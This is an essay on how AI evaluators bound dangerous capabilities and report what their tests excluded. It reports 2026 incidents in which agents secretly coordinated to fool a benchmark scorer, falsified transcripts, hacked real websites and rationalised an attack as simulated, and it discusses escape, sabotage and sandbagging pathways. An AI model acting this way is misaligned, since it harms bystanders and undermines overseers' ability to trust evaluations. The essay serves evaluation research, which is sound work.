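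AISI has since begun to restrict internet access more tightly and to monitor tests as they run. This protects bystanders, but it also makes the tests harder than a real attack, since real attackers can reach people. A system that fails on a sealed range might succeed if it could deceive someone. Testers can simulate some of the missing conditions. In September 2026, AISI reported that GPT-6 Astra carries out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks, which reach a target through software it relies on, in simulations that expose no real people.

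### Agents that worked together

OpenAI lost control of a larger test in the same month. It had launched tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a cyber benchmark, and meant each to work alone. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 of them had discovered a way to communicate and exchanged over 70,000 messages and files. About 700 later took part in the attack on Hugging Face. Many had been given impossible tasks by mistake, and they were looking for a general way to fool the program that scored them.

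The assumption that agents work in isolation failed here, and that matters more than a larger number of attempts would. METR found that the agents reached milestones together that they could not have reached alone. Some risked failing their own task to run experiments that would inform the others. Assignments that originated with one agent reached 9 of 30 randomly chosen agents.

A bound based on accurate tests of single agents can fail for a group of agents that share their discoveries. Suppose an attack needs three separate discoveries, and an agent makes each of them with an independent probability of 10%. An agent working alone succeeds one time in 1,000, so a tester could easily see 300 failures in a row. By the formula for repeated attempts, those failures put the chance that at least one of 50 agents succeeds at no more than 39%. The true chance is 4.9% if the agents don't share. If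 they do share, at least one of the 50 will almost certainly make each discovery, and the chance that the group gets all three is 98.5%.

A small test would also have been unlikely to reveal the problem. Even if OpenAI launched only 20,000 agents, at most 6% joined the channel, and an agent can join a channel only after another agent has opened it. Evaluators who want a bound that covers cooperating agents have to test groups about as large as an attacker could afford to run.

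The incident also cast doubt on the test's transcripts. METR found that agents had falsified some entries in about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated, always on a small scale. An evaluator who counts failures by reading transcripts assumes that they are accurate.

METR's figures are approximate because three investigators spent six days at OpenAI, were missing some communications from their data, and had to delegate much of the analysis to AI agents that they describe as often unreliable. These limits don't cast doubt on the finding that isolation failed. One of the investigators published a personal account in Planned Obsolescence titled *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, which suggests that even specialists find it hard to list such routes in advance.

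Anthropic made a similar mistake by assuming that its test environment was closed and that it would soon notice if it was not. Thezvi notes that its agents had unintended internet access 141,006 times during one evaluation and hacked real websites in three incidents. That is about one incident in 47,000, far too rare to expect in a few hundred trial runs. According to a letter to the company from US Rep. Casar's office, the earliest incident occurred in April 2026 and went unnoticed for about three months. Anthropic started its review two days after OpenAI disclosed a similar failure. In one case, Mythos 5 recognised that publishing a software package would be a real attack if its environment were real, then persuaded itself that it was in a simulation.

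### How a possible flaw limits a low estimate

Errors of this kind put a floor under any estimate of a small risk, as Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, argue. When an expert calculates that a catastrophe has a one-in-a-billion chance, the figure holds only if the expert's argument is sound. Let X be the catastrophe and A the soundness of the argument. Then

P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

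and the calculation supplies only P(X | A). If the argument has a one-in-a-thousand chance of being flawed, and the catastrophe a one-in-a-thousand chance of happening if it is, the total is just over one in a million, a thousand times the expert's figure.

The same formula applies to an exclusion bound. Suppose a test limits the chance of harm to 0.1%, the threat model has a 5% chance of being wrong, and the risk is 10% if it is wrong. The total is

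0.95 × 0.1% + 0.05 × 10% ≈ 0.6%

and about five sixths of it comes from the possible flaw. (Treating a confidence limit as a probability is crude, but it affects only the smaller term.) Reaching a limit of 0.1% takes about 3,000 failed runs. With 30,000 runs, the evaluator could lower the limit to 0.01%, but the total would only fall to 0.51%. Halving the chance of a flaw would bring it down to 0.35%. Beyond a certain point, time spent checking the threat model is worth more than further runs.

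Ord and colleagues' argument matters little for the weak bounds that most published tests support. Ten failures give a limit of 25.9%, and when that replaces the 0.1% in the formula, the result is 25.1%, slightly below the limit. Ord and colleagues acknowledge that doubt about an argument can lower an estimate as well as raise it. It raises estimates close to zero because almost any alternative value is higher. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) gives the extreme example of a physicist who spoke of a probability below 10⁻⁴⁰ that the Large Hadron Collider would cause a black-hole disaster, which is far smaller than any believable chance of a mistake in the reasoning behind it.

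To gauge how likely a flaw is, Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 0.1% and 1% of papers if all journals received as much scrutiny as the leading ones, and only conspicuous errors lead to retraction. They also cite a 1–2% rate of dosing errors in hospitals, where mistakes can kill. The risk grows with each step of an argument. If each of the seven steps in the insider example had an independent 1% chance of containing a serious mistake, the chance of at least one would be 6.8%. After the incidents of 2026, a 5% chance of a flaw looks low for an argument that depends on a closed test environment, although not every flaw would matter to the bound.

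Anthropic had to revise a risk estimate because an assumption turned out to be false. According to rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), the company retroactively raised its estimate of the risk from known chemical and biological weapons, though to no higher than "low", after disclosing a gap in its biological filters for contractors' chats.

The risk if the argument fails is the hardest number to estimate. A flawed argument can still have a true conclusion. The safety case for an earlier collider in New York, the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider, relied on the fact that cosmic rays have struck the Moon and stars for billions of years without destroying them. When the collider had been running for five years, Tegmark and Bostrom pointed out that people can only observe a world that has survived, so its survival is weaker evidence of safety than it seems. After they corrected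 for this, the estimated risk was still under 10⁻¹² a year.

Omitted factors can also make the real outcome exceed the estimate. The designers of the 1954 Castle Bravo nuclear test expected a yield of 4 to 8 megatons and got 15, because their model omitted a reaction involving one form of lithium in the fuel, and that reaction supplied most of the energy. Fallout from the test killed a Japanese fisherman. The designers made this omission even though they understood the physics well and had every reason to be careful.

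Ord and colleagues conclude that choosing the most pessimistic values a model allows is not enough. This is a serious objection to the optimistic view of minimal threat models, which relies on making every simplification in the attacker's favour. Generous assumptions protect against wrong parameter values, but not against factors the model omits. The designers of Castle Bravo could have been pessimistic about every reaction they had included and still missed the effect of the one they had left out.

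Some readers find the argument too strong, since any safety claim might be flawed. Ord and colleagues reply that using independent arguments reduces the problem. If two arguments each gave a limit of 0.1% and had separate 5% chances of being wrong, the chance that both were wrong would be 0.25%, and the total in the example would fall from 0.6% to about 0.12%. The physicists who assessed the risk of black holes at the Large Hadron Collider also used several arguments. They argued that such black holes would evaporate, that stable ones would be unlikely to lose their electric charge, and that even stable, neutral ones would either grow too slowly to matter or already have destroyed stars that astronomers can still see.

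AI evaluators can combine a bound on a system's ability with evidence that safeguards would block its use. But if two tests both assume honest transcripts or the same bottleneck, both will fail when that assumption is wrong, so the second test adds much less than a calculation that treats them as independent would imply.

### What simplified models miss in physics

Physicists have measured how well simplified models stand in for a fuller theory. ATLAS had tested over 310,000 parameter combinations from a 19-parameter version of supersymmetry against 22 of its searches, simulating the collisions in full, and had excluded about 40% of them. In *On the coverage of the pMSSM by simplified model results*, Ambrogi, Kraml and colleagues (2017) took about 84,000 of the excluded combinations, broke each one down into simplified models, and checked these against the published limits.

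The simplified models excluded about 50,000 of the combinations that the full analysis rules out, or 59%. The share was 55% for one of the two families of theories in the study and 63% for the other.

Most of the points that escaped exclusion did so because the published models left out something simple, such as a collision that produces two different particles or a pair of particles that decay in different ways, not because the full theory was too complicated. Long chains of decays dominated in only a few cases. With a strict enough limit on a single missing combination, the simplified models would have excluded about 9,200 more points and covered 70%. Adding up the signal from several routes also helped. When Ambrogi and colleagues could use only limits on one route at a time, they excluded 50%.

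An evaluator who tests an AI system on a few clean scenarios may miss simple combinations, such as a person doing one step of an attack while the system does the rest. The evaluator could address this by testing the most likely combinations before making any single scenario more elaborate.

The 59% figure does not carry over to AI, however. The physicists' simplified models erred on the safe side, failing to exclude theories that could have been excluded. In AI evaluation, the worrying error is the opposite one, where a minimal model clears a system that a full analysis would not. Ambrogi and colleagues could not measure how often the opposite kind of error occurs, because they studied only combinations that ATLAS had already excluded.

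They could avoid that error because they compared production rates as well as masses. Laa (2017), a member of the same team, explains in a shorter paper with the same title that mass limits from simplified models are "highly model dependent", whereas limits on production rates can constrain other theories. A mass limit depends on how the particle is assumed to decay, so it may wrongly exclude a particle that usually decays differently. In AI, the equivalent of a production rate is the success rate on a stated step under stated conditions, which anyone can use in another threat model containing that step. A claim that no system with a time horizon under 20 hours can replicate on its own is more like a mass limit, because it depends on which tasks replication involves.

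Testers could run a comparable study of AI systems by building a range with many routes to the goal and testing a number of systems on both the supposed bottleneck and the whole range. They would then count the systems that failed at the bottleneck but still reached the goal.

### Arguing that nothing important is missing

An evaluator who treats *r* as negligible has to argue that no important pathway is missing. Anthropic attempted this for misalignment in its August 2026 Risk Report. The blog post *Making sense of the misalignment risk model* explains that the company listed eight pathways to catastrophe, including sabotage of safety research, poisoning of the data that trains later models, and escape to outside computers. Anthropic treated harm through any other pathway as a separate quantity. Claim 7 is that this quantity is low because the threat modelling is sufficient.

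Thezvi's blog post summarises the argument for Claim 7 as saying that Anthropic thought carefully about how misalignment could lead to catastrophe and these were the pathways it could think of. Thezvi considers the list useful but rejects the inference that ruling out eight pathways rules out the rest. Anthropic knew about the eight when it designed its defences, so its success against them is a poor guide to how it would handle a pathway it had not foreseen. The eight would be better evidence if they had been a "held out test set", a group of threats that nobody had prepared for.

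Even if Anthropic showed that all eight pathways were safe, and the eight were a random sample of all pathways, up to 31% of all pathways could still be unsafe at 95% confidence, by the same formula that applies to eight failed test runs. Anthropic presumably chose the pathways that worried it most. Showing that those are safe is more reassuring than showing the same for a random sample, but only if the company is good at judging which pathways are worst.

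The incidents of 2026 are the closest thing to a held-out test. According to thezvi, Anthropic's threat model covers intentional harm but not sloppy work or honest mistakes, and most of the damage around the Hugging Face attack was incidental to what the agents were trying to do. This suggests that the list omits a class of harm. But none of the incidents was a catastrophe, so they do not refute Claim 7, which concerns only catastrophic harm.

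An earlier version of Anthropic's scaling policy contained a coverage test, which asked the company to argue that it had evaluated every important threat model. This rightly placed the burden of proof on the developer, but such an argument is hard to judge from outside unless the developer also says how it searched, who searched, and what would have counted as finding something. The list of threat models is also not stable. *Lessons Learned from the First Misalignment Safety Case* (Bowman, 2025) describes Anthropic's pilot report on Claude Opus 4, which took six months and information from hundreds of people. The report had nine pathways, which Anthropic called "representative", a weaker claim than "sufficient".

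Other companies commit to less. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored twelve companies' safety policies and gave most of them near-zero scores for commitments to look for previously unknown risks. The policies concentrate on categories fixed in advance, such as biological weapons and hacking. The scores cover only written commitments, so some companies may search more widely than their policies require. Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025), in *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*, criticize current methods more generally for relying on undocumented assumptions and often making no serious attempt to assess the set of pathways to harm.

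According to thezvi, Anthropic's claims together implied that the risk from the eight pathways was "very low", but the company rated it "low" because its uncertainty had increased. Ord and colleagues recommend making this adjustment to allow for being wrong, but Anthropic made it in words instead of numbers, so readers can't tell how likely it thought a flaw was or how bad it expected the consequences to be.

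The overlap between two separately made lists of pathways can be used to estimate how many both have missed. Ecologists estimate animal populations in the same way, by catching, marking and recatching animals. Ord and colleagues suggest that one team should assess the risk while another tries to demonstrate it, with several rounds of mutual criticism. These teams could produce the two lists if they began by working separately. Suppose one team lists eight pathways, the other ten, and five appear on both. The estimated total is 8 × 10 / 5 = 16, of which the teams have found 13, so about three are missing. Experts with similar training tend to think of the same things, which increases the overlap and makes the estimate too low, so the teams should be as different as possible. For the same reason, a large estimate of missing pathways would be more informative than a small one.

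Detailed risk models can include more routes, but only routes that somebody has thought of. A bound protects better against omitted routes when it applies to a bottleneck, a step that the harm itself requires. Anyone making a biological weapon has to obtain and handle biological material, so a bound on that step also covers plans that no expert has imagined. Attacks on software seldom have such a step. "The Last Ones" has 32 steps, but an agent with internet access can try to skip all of them by persuading a stranger to run its code.

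## How to report what a test excluded

Readers can allow for an omitted factor only if the evaluator tells them what the test left out. To check an exclusion bound, they need:

1. The threat model and its parameters, including who the attacker is and how many attempts they get.
2. The values that the evaluator held fixed, such as the attacker's choice of target.
3. The capability threshold, where it came from and when the evaluator set it.
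4. The sensitivity, calculated before the test.
5. The number of runs and successes, including any runs that the evaluator discarded or did not publish.
6. The observed limit and its confidence level.
7. The elicitation effort, with evidence that the test can detect the ability.
8. The known omissions, and whether each makes a real attack easier or harder than the test.
9. The events that would void the result, and its expiry date.

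### A sample statement

All of this fits on one page. The following statement describes an imaginary test of the insider threat, with limits calculated from the formulas for zero and one success.

> This test concerns an employee without security training who uses System A, version 3, to shut down part of a power plant. The employee must get from an office machine to the control machines unnoticed, and has two attempts. The plant's operator accepts at most a 10% chance that the employee ever gets through, so the highest acceptable success rate is 5.1% per attempt. We assumed that the employee picks the right target and that every unnoticed crossing causes a shutdown. Before testing, we gave an outside reviewer this threshold and a plan for 60 runs. With one success, we could exclude only success rates above 7.7%, and we would not claim that the threat is below the threshold. System A failed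 all 60 runs, so we exclude success rates above 4.9% at 95% confidence, which keeps the chance of success in two independent attempts below 10%. We discarded no runs and did not test this version on any other occasion. Each run started afresh on a different network, with safeguards off, standard attack tools and 100 million tokens. Three engineers spent four weeks on prompts, tools and fine-tuning, and scores on practice networks stopped rising in the third week. A human expert with the same tools crossed 8 of 10 test networks unnoticed. No defenders hunted for the intruder, which made the test easier than a real attack. The lack of internet access made it harder, so the bound does not cover attacks that use the internet. The system also worked alone. We assume that an untrained employee would not improve its success rate, but have not tested this. This result expires in six months, or sooner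 if the developer changes the system, its weights leak, new tools raise its scores on the practice networks, or anyone finds a serious fault in the test.

These evaluators took a risk by planning only 60 runs. A system with a true success rate of 1%, well below the threshold, would have had a 45% chance of succeeding at least once, which would have kept the test from excluding the threshold rate.

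### The same result, misreported

A press release might describe the same test like this:

> We tested System A 60 times on a realistic power-plant network, and its success rate was 0%. We are 95% confident that it cannot help anyone attack a power plant.

The count and the observed rate are correct, but the press release misleads readers in several ways:

- It gives the observed rate of 0% and leaves out the limit. The runs are compatible with a success rate of 4.9%, at which an attacker with 20 attempts would get through 63% of the time.
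- It attaches the 95% to the wrong claim. In the full statement, the figure belongs to the limit on the success rate. It does not allow for a wrong threat model, so it can't be the probability that a plant is safe.
- "Cannot help anyone" includes hostile states and people with a hundred attempts. The full statement covers one untrained employee with two. Even a third attempt would raise the limit on the total chance to 13.9%, above what the operator accepts.
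- "Help" suggests that somebody tested people working with the system, but the system worked alone.
- "Realistic" hides the omissions. A reader who knew that the system was offline could ask what it might have done by writing to a stranger.
- Without the elicitation effort and the human expert's result, readers can't rule out that a broken tool caused all 60 failures.
- There is no expiry date, so people may still quote the result after the developer has released version 4.

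The press release also doesn't mention whether there were other tests. Suppose an evaluator repeats the 60-run test up to three times and publishes the first set without a success. A system with a true success rate of 4.9% then has a 14% chance of a published result with no successes, compared with 5% for a single test. *Evaluation Cards* (2026), a proposed format for reporting evaluations, therefore includes questions about unreported tests and earlier versions of the model.

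### Declaring and defending assumptions

The untested assumption about the employee is the kind that developers would have to disclose under the proposal in *Declare and Justify* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024). The paper proposes that regulators require developers who use evaluations to argue for safety to publish a list of their assumptions and justify each one, and that outside experts review the justifications.

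"Declare and Justify" names three assumptions behind tests of an existing model: that the evaluators have considered every relevant threat, that failure on the test task implies failure on the dangerous one, and that elicitation was adequate. It adds seven more for predictions about future models. One is that a simpler ability will appear before the dangerous one, with a large enough gap in computing power between them for evaluators to notice and stop.

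As in their other 2024 paper, Barnett and Thiergart are more hopeful about evaluations of misuse by people, where they think developers could potentially justify the first three assumptions. For AI systems acting on their own, they see no clear way to justify the assumptions about test tasks and elicitation.

If a developer cannot defend an assumption, nobody should draw conclusions from the test about anything beyond the test itself. In the sample statement, evaluators who could not defend the assumption about the employee would have to withdraw the claim about the plant. They could still report that the system, working alone, has a success rate below 4.9% on networks like these. This rule seems right, and evaluators can follow it without waiting for a law.

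The second consequence is much more drastic. Barnett and Thiergart suggest that regulators could halt development if the list is missing or the justifications are inadequate, and that for high-risk systems the assumptions should hold "with very high probability". They also believe that nobody can currently justify the assumption of full elicitation for a system acting on its own. A strict version of the rule would therefore stop work on any high-risk system that might act on its own. People who think the risk of catastrophe is high may welcome that. Others will object that the rule doesn't distinguish between a developer with a weak argument and one with the best argument current science allows.

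Lawmakers have since required developers to publish or submit their safety policies, which is a weaker demand. Stelling and colleagues describe two examples. Companies that sign the European Union's code of practice must give the EU's AI Office a safety policy that meets specified criteria. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish theirs and allows fines of up to $1 million for each violation of a developer's own policy, though what counts as a violation is legally unclear. A company with a vague policy is therefore less likely to be fined. Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report comes closer to the proposal because it makes numbered claims that outsiders can dispute one by one.

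### Reporting standards

Most of the progress has been in voluntary standards. In *Frontier Capability Assessments*, the Frontier Model Forum says that developers' reports on bottleneck tests may include how the developer chose the threshold, why a given score does or does not mean the bottleneck is gone, and a margin of error. It also advises caution with negative results, because a slightly different scenario or a larger sample might reveal the ability. The Forum presents these as emerging practices, so a company that omits them breaks no commitment.

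McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025), in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, turned similar advice into something that outsiders can score. Their standard has 28 criteria for reporting benchmark tests of chemical and biological abilities, and they consulted 23 experts from government, companies, universities and civil society. Each criterion has a minimum, which earns half a point, and a fuller version, which earns a whole one. Several match the needs of an exclusion bound closely:

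- which scores would rule an ability in or out, and whether the evaluators chose them before the test
- the number of runs, with a confidence interval or similar measure
- the elicitation methods, including limits on time and tokens
- what evidence would have changed the conclusion, and whether the evaluators registered this in advance

STREAM also covers how long the safety team had to consider the results before release and whether anyone disagreed about them, neither of which is in the checklist above. But a report can satisfy every criterion without giving the test's sensitivity or the direction of each omission. It must predict how performance may improve over the next few months, but it doesn't need an expiry date. McCaslin and colleagues stress that they grade the reporting and not the test. A developer could earn full marks for clearly describing a bad test, though readers could then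 see that it was bad.

*EvalCards* (Dhar, Sánchez Villegas and colleagues, 2025) later proposed a concise summary format to make results easier to reproduce and understand, and evaluators easier to hold to account. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (2026), a group of nine countries and the European Union, has issued its first best-practice guidance for independent evaluators. AISI expects the guidance to make evaluations easier to compare.

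### How published reports score

*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) applied STREAM to the reports for OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. All three reports date from the spring of 2025, before STREAM existed. Of its 23 criteria, eight were fully met by at least one report, and another eight were partly met by at least one. No report met the remaining seven. Two of these, full details of elicitation and the conditions that would have falsified the conclusion, are essential to an exclusion bound.

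Individual tests met fewer criteria than these combined figures suggest. The best-documented test in the Opus 4 report at least partly met 11 of 23 criteria, the best in the o3 report 11 of 20, and the best in the Gemini report 5 of 19. McCaslin and colleagues consider a report sufficient for independent scrutiny only if it fully satisfies every criterion, so all three reports fell far short.

Two of the gaps could have changed a reader's conclusion. In the o3 report, o3 and its predecessor, o1, both scored 59% on a virology troubleshooting test. OpenAI had used a version in which the model picks one correct answer. When the test's makers later used their harder version, in which the model must find all the correct answers, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%. A reader who saw only the first result might have cleared o3 because it scored no better than o1.

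The Gemini report compared the model with earlier Gemini models but not with people. When Reed and colleagues added scores for human experts, the model was ahead on three of six tests and plausibly level on the other three, although the experts had taken a harder version of one test. These results did not rule out any risk by the expert-level standard that developers often use.

The scores call for some caution because all three graders had helped to write STREAM, though they sent their judgements to the companies for comment. They also chose reports among the most detailed of the time, so other companies probably did worse. The results may not hold for reports from late 2026. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) ranks OpenAI first for risk assessment because of its broader set of tests and work with outside testers, and gives failing overall grades to xAI,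 DeepSeek and Mistral. But a company can test widely without publishing enough for readers to check any one bound.

The companies' general policies also score poorly. Stelling and colleagues graded twelve of them on 65 criteria and found a median score of 18%, with Cohere lowest at 8% and Anthropic highest at 34%. The median was 16% for identifying risks, which includes modelling how a risk turns into harm. A company that matched the best policy on every criterion in this area would reach only 47%. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would tolerate, and many used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without a way to measure them. A developer that states no tolerance can't explain where its capability threshold comes from, whereas the sample statement bases its threshold on the operator's 10%.

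### Keeping details from attackers

Developers have a good reason to withhold some of this. Attackers could learn from a full threat model which step is hardest, and from a description of successful elicitation how to get more out of a model. The Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI-Bio Safety Evaluations* (2025) therefore recommends publishing the research question, the general method, the main findings and the limitations. It would restrict full threat models and detailed methods to trusted parties, such as government agencies and other developers, and specific weaknesses and private test data to those who need them to manage the risk.

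Under this scheme, readers would not see the threat model or the details of elicitation, which are two of the things they most need to check a bound. The Forum reports that some experts want more openness when a developer claims that a model lacks an ability, since such a result reveals less that attackers could use. That is a fair point about the model, but the threat model could still help someone who has access to a stronger system. The Forum also notes that many experts want developers to publish their elicitation methods, and that developers could at least publish how many hours they spent on elicitation.

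Publishing test tasks also lets later models train on them and pass from memory. This error is conservative for an exclusion bound because it makes a null result less likely. But a developer who knows the tasks could train a model to fail them while leaving the underlying ability intact, which would make the bound too low.

SecureBio, an independent organisation that tests models for biological risks, guards against both. It keeps a set of tasks that it shares with nobody and checks whether models do unusually well or badly on the others. It reports only summary scores, so that developers can't tell which tasks their models failed, and puts marker text in its tests to help detect leaks. Readers can still get an idea of the tasks from one published example, with the pathogen's name blacked out if necessary, as both the Forum and McCaslin and colleagues recommend.

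Evaluators can also keep a threshold private and prove later that they set it in advance. *Evaluation Cards* mentions publishing a hash, a short string calculated from a document. The hash does not reveal the document, but anyone who sees the document later can check that the two match. A match doesn't prove that the threshold was sensible. An evaluator could also publish hashes of several plans and later reveal only the most convenient one, so an outside reviewer should hold the plan as well.

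Under STREAM, a developer can omit details that must stay secret without losing marks if an independent party has seen them and confirms the relevant point in the published report. The Frontier Model Forum's *Third Party Assessments* (2025) also describes outside assessment as a way to confirm safety claims, "where appropriate". The value of such confirmation depends on who controls it. OpenAI had the right to block some of METR's conclusions about GPT-5, though it did not use that right. SecureBio follows a stricter standard, AEF-1, which it developed with other evaluators. Developers may ask SecureBio to remove confidential business information but may not remove unfavourable findings, and SecureBio discloses whether any redaction materially affects its conclusions.

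In the sample statement, the evaluators could redact the network designs, tools and prompts and still publish the 60 runs, the limit, the threshold and the expiry date. Readers could then check the arithmetic, but they would have to rely on the reviewer to assess the threat model and the elicitation. The reviewer should therefore state which of these they examined, how long they had and what they were not allowed to see.
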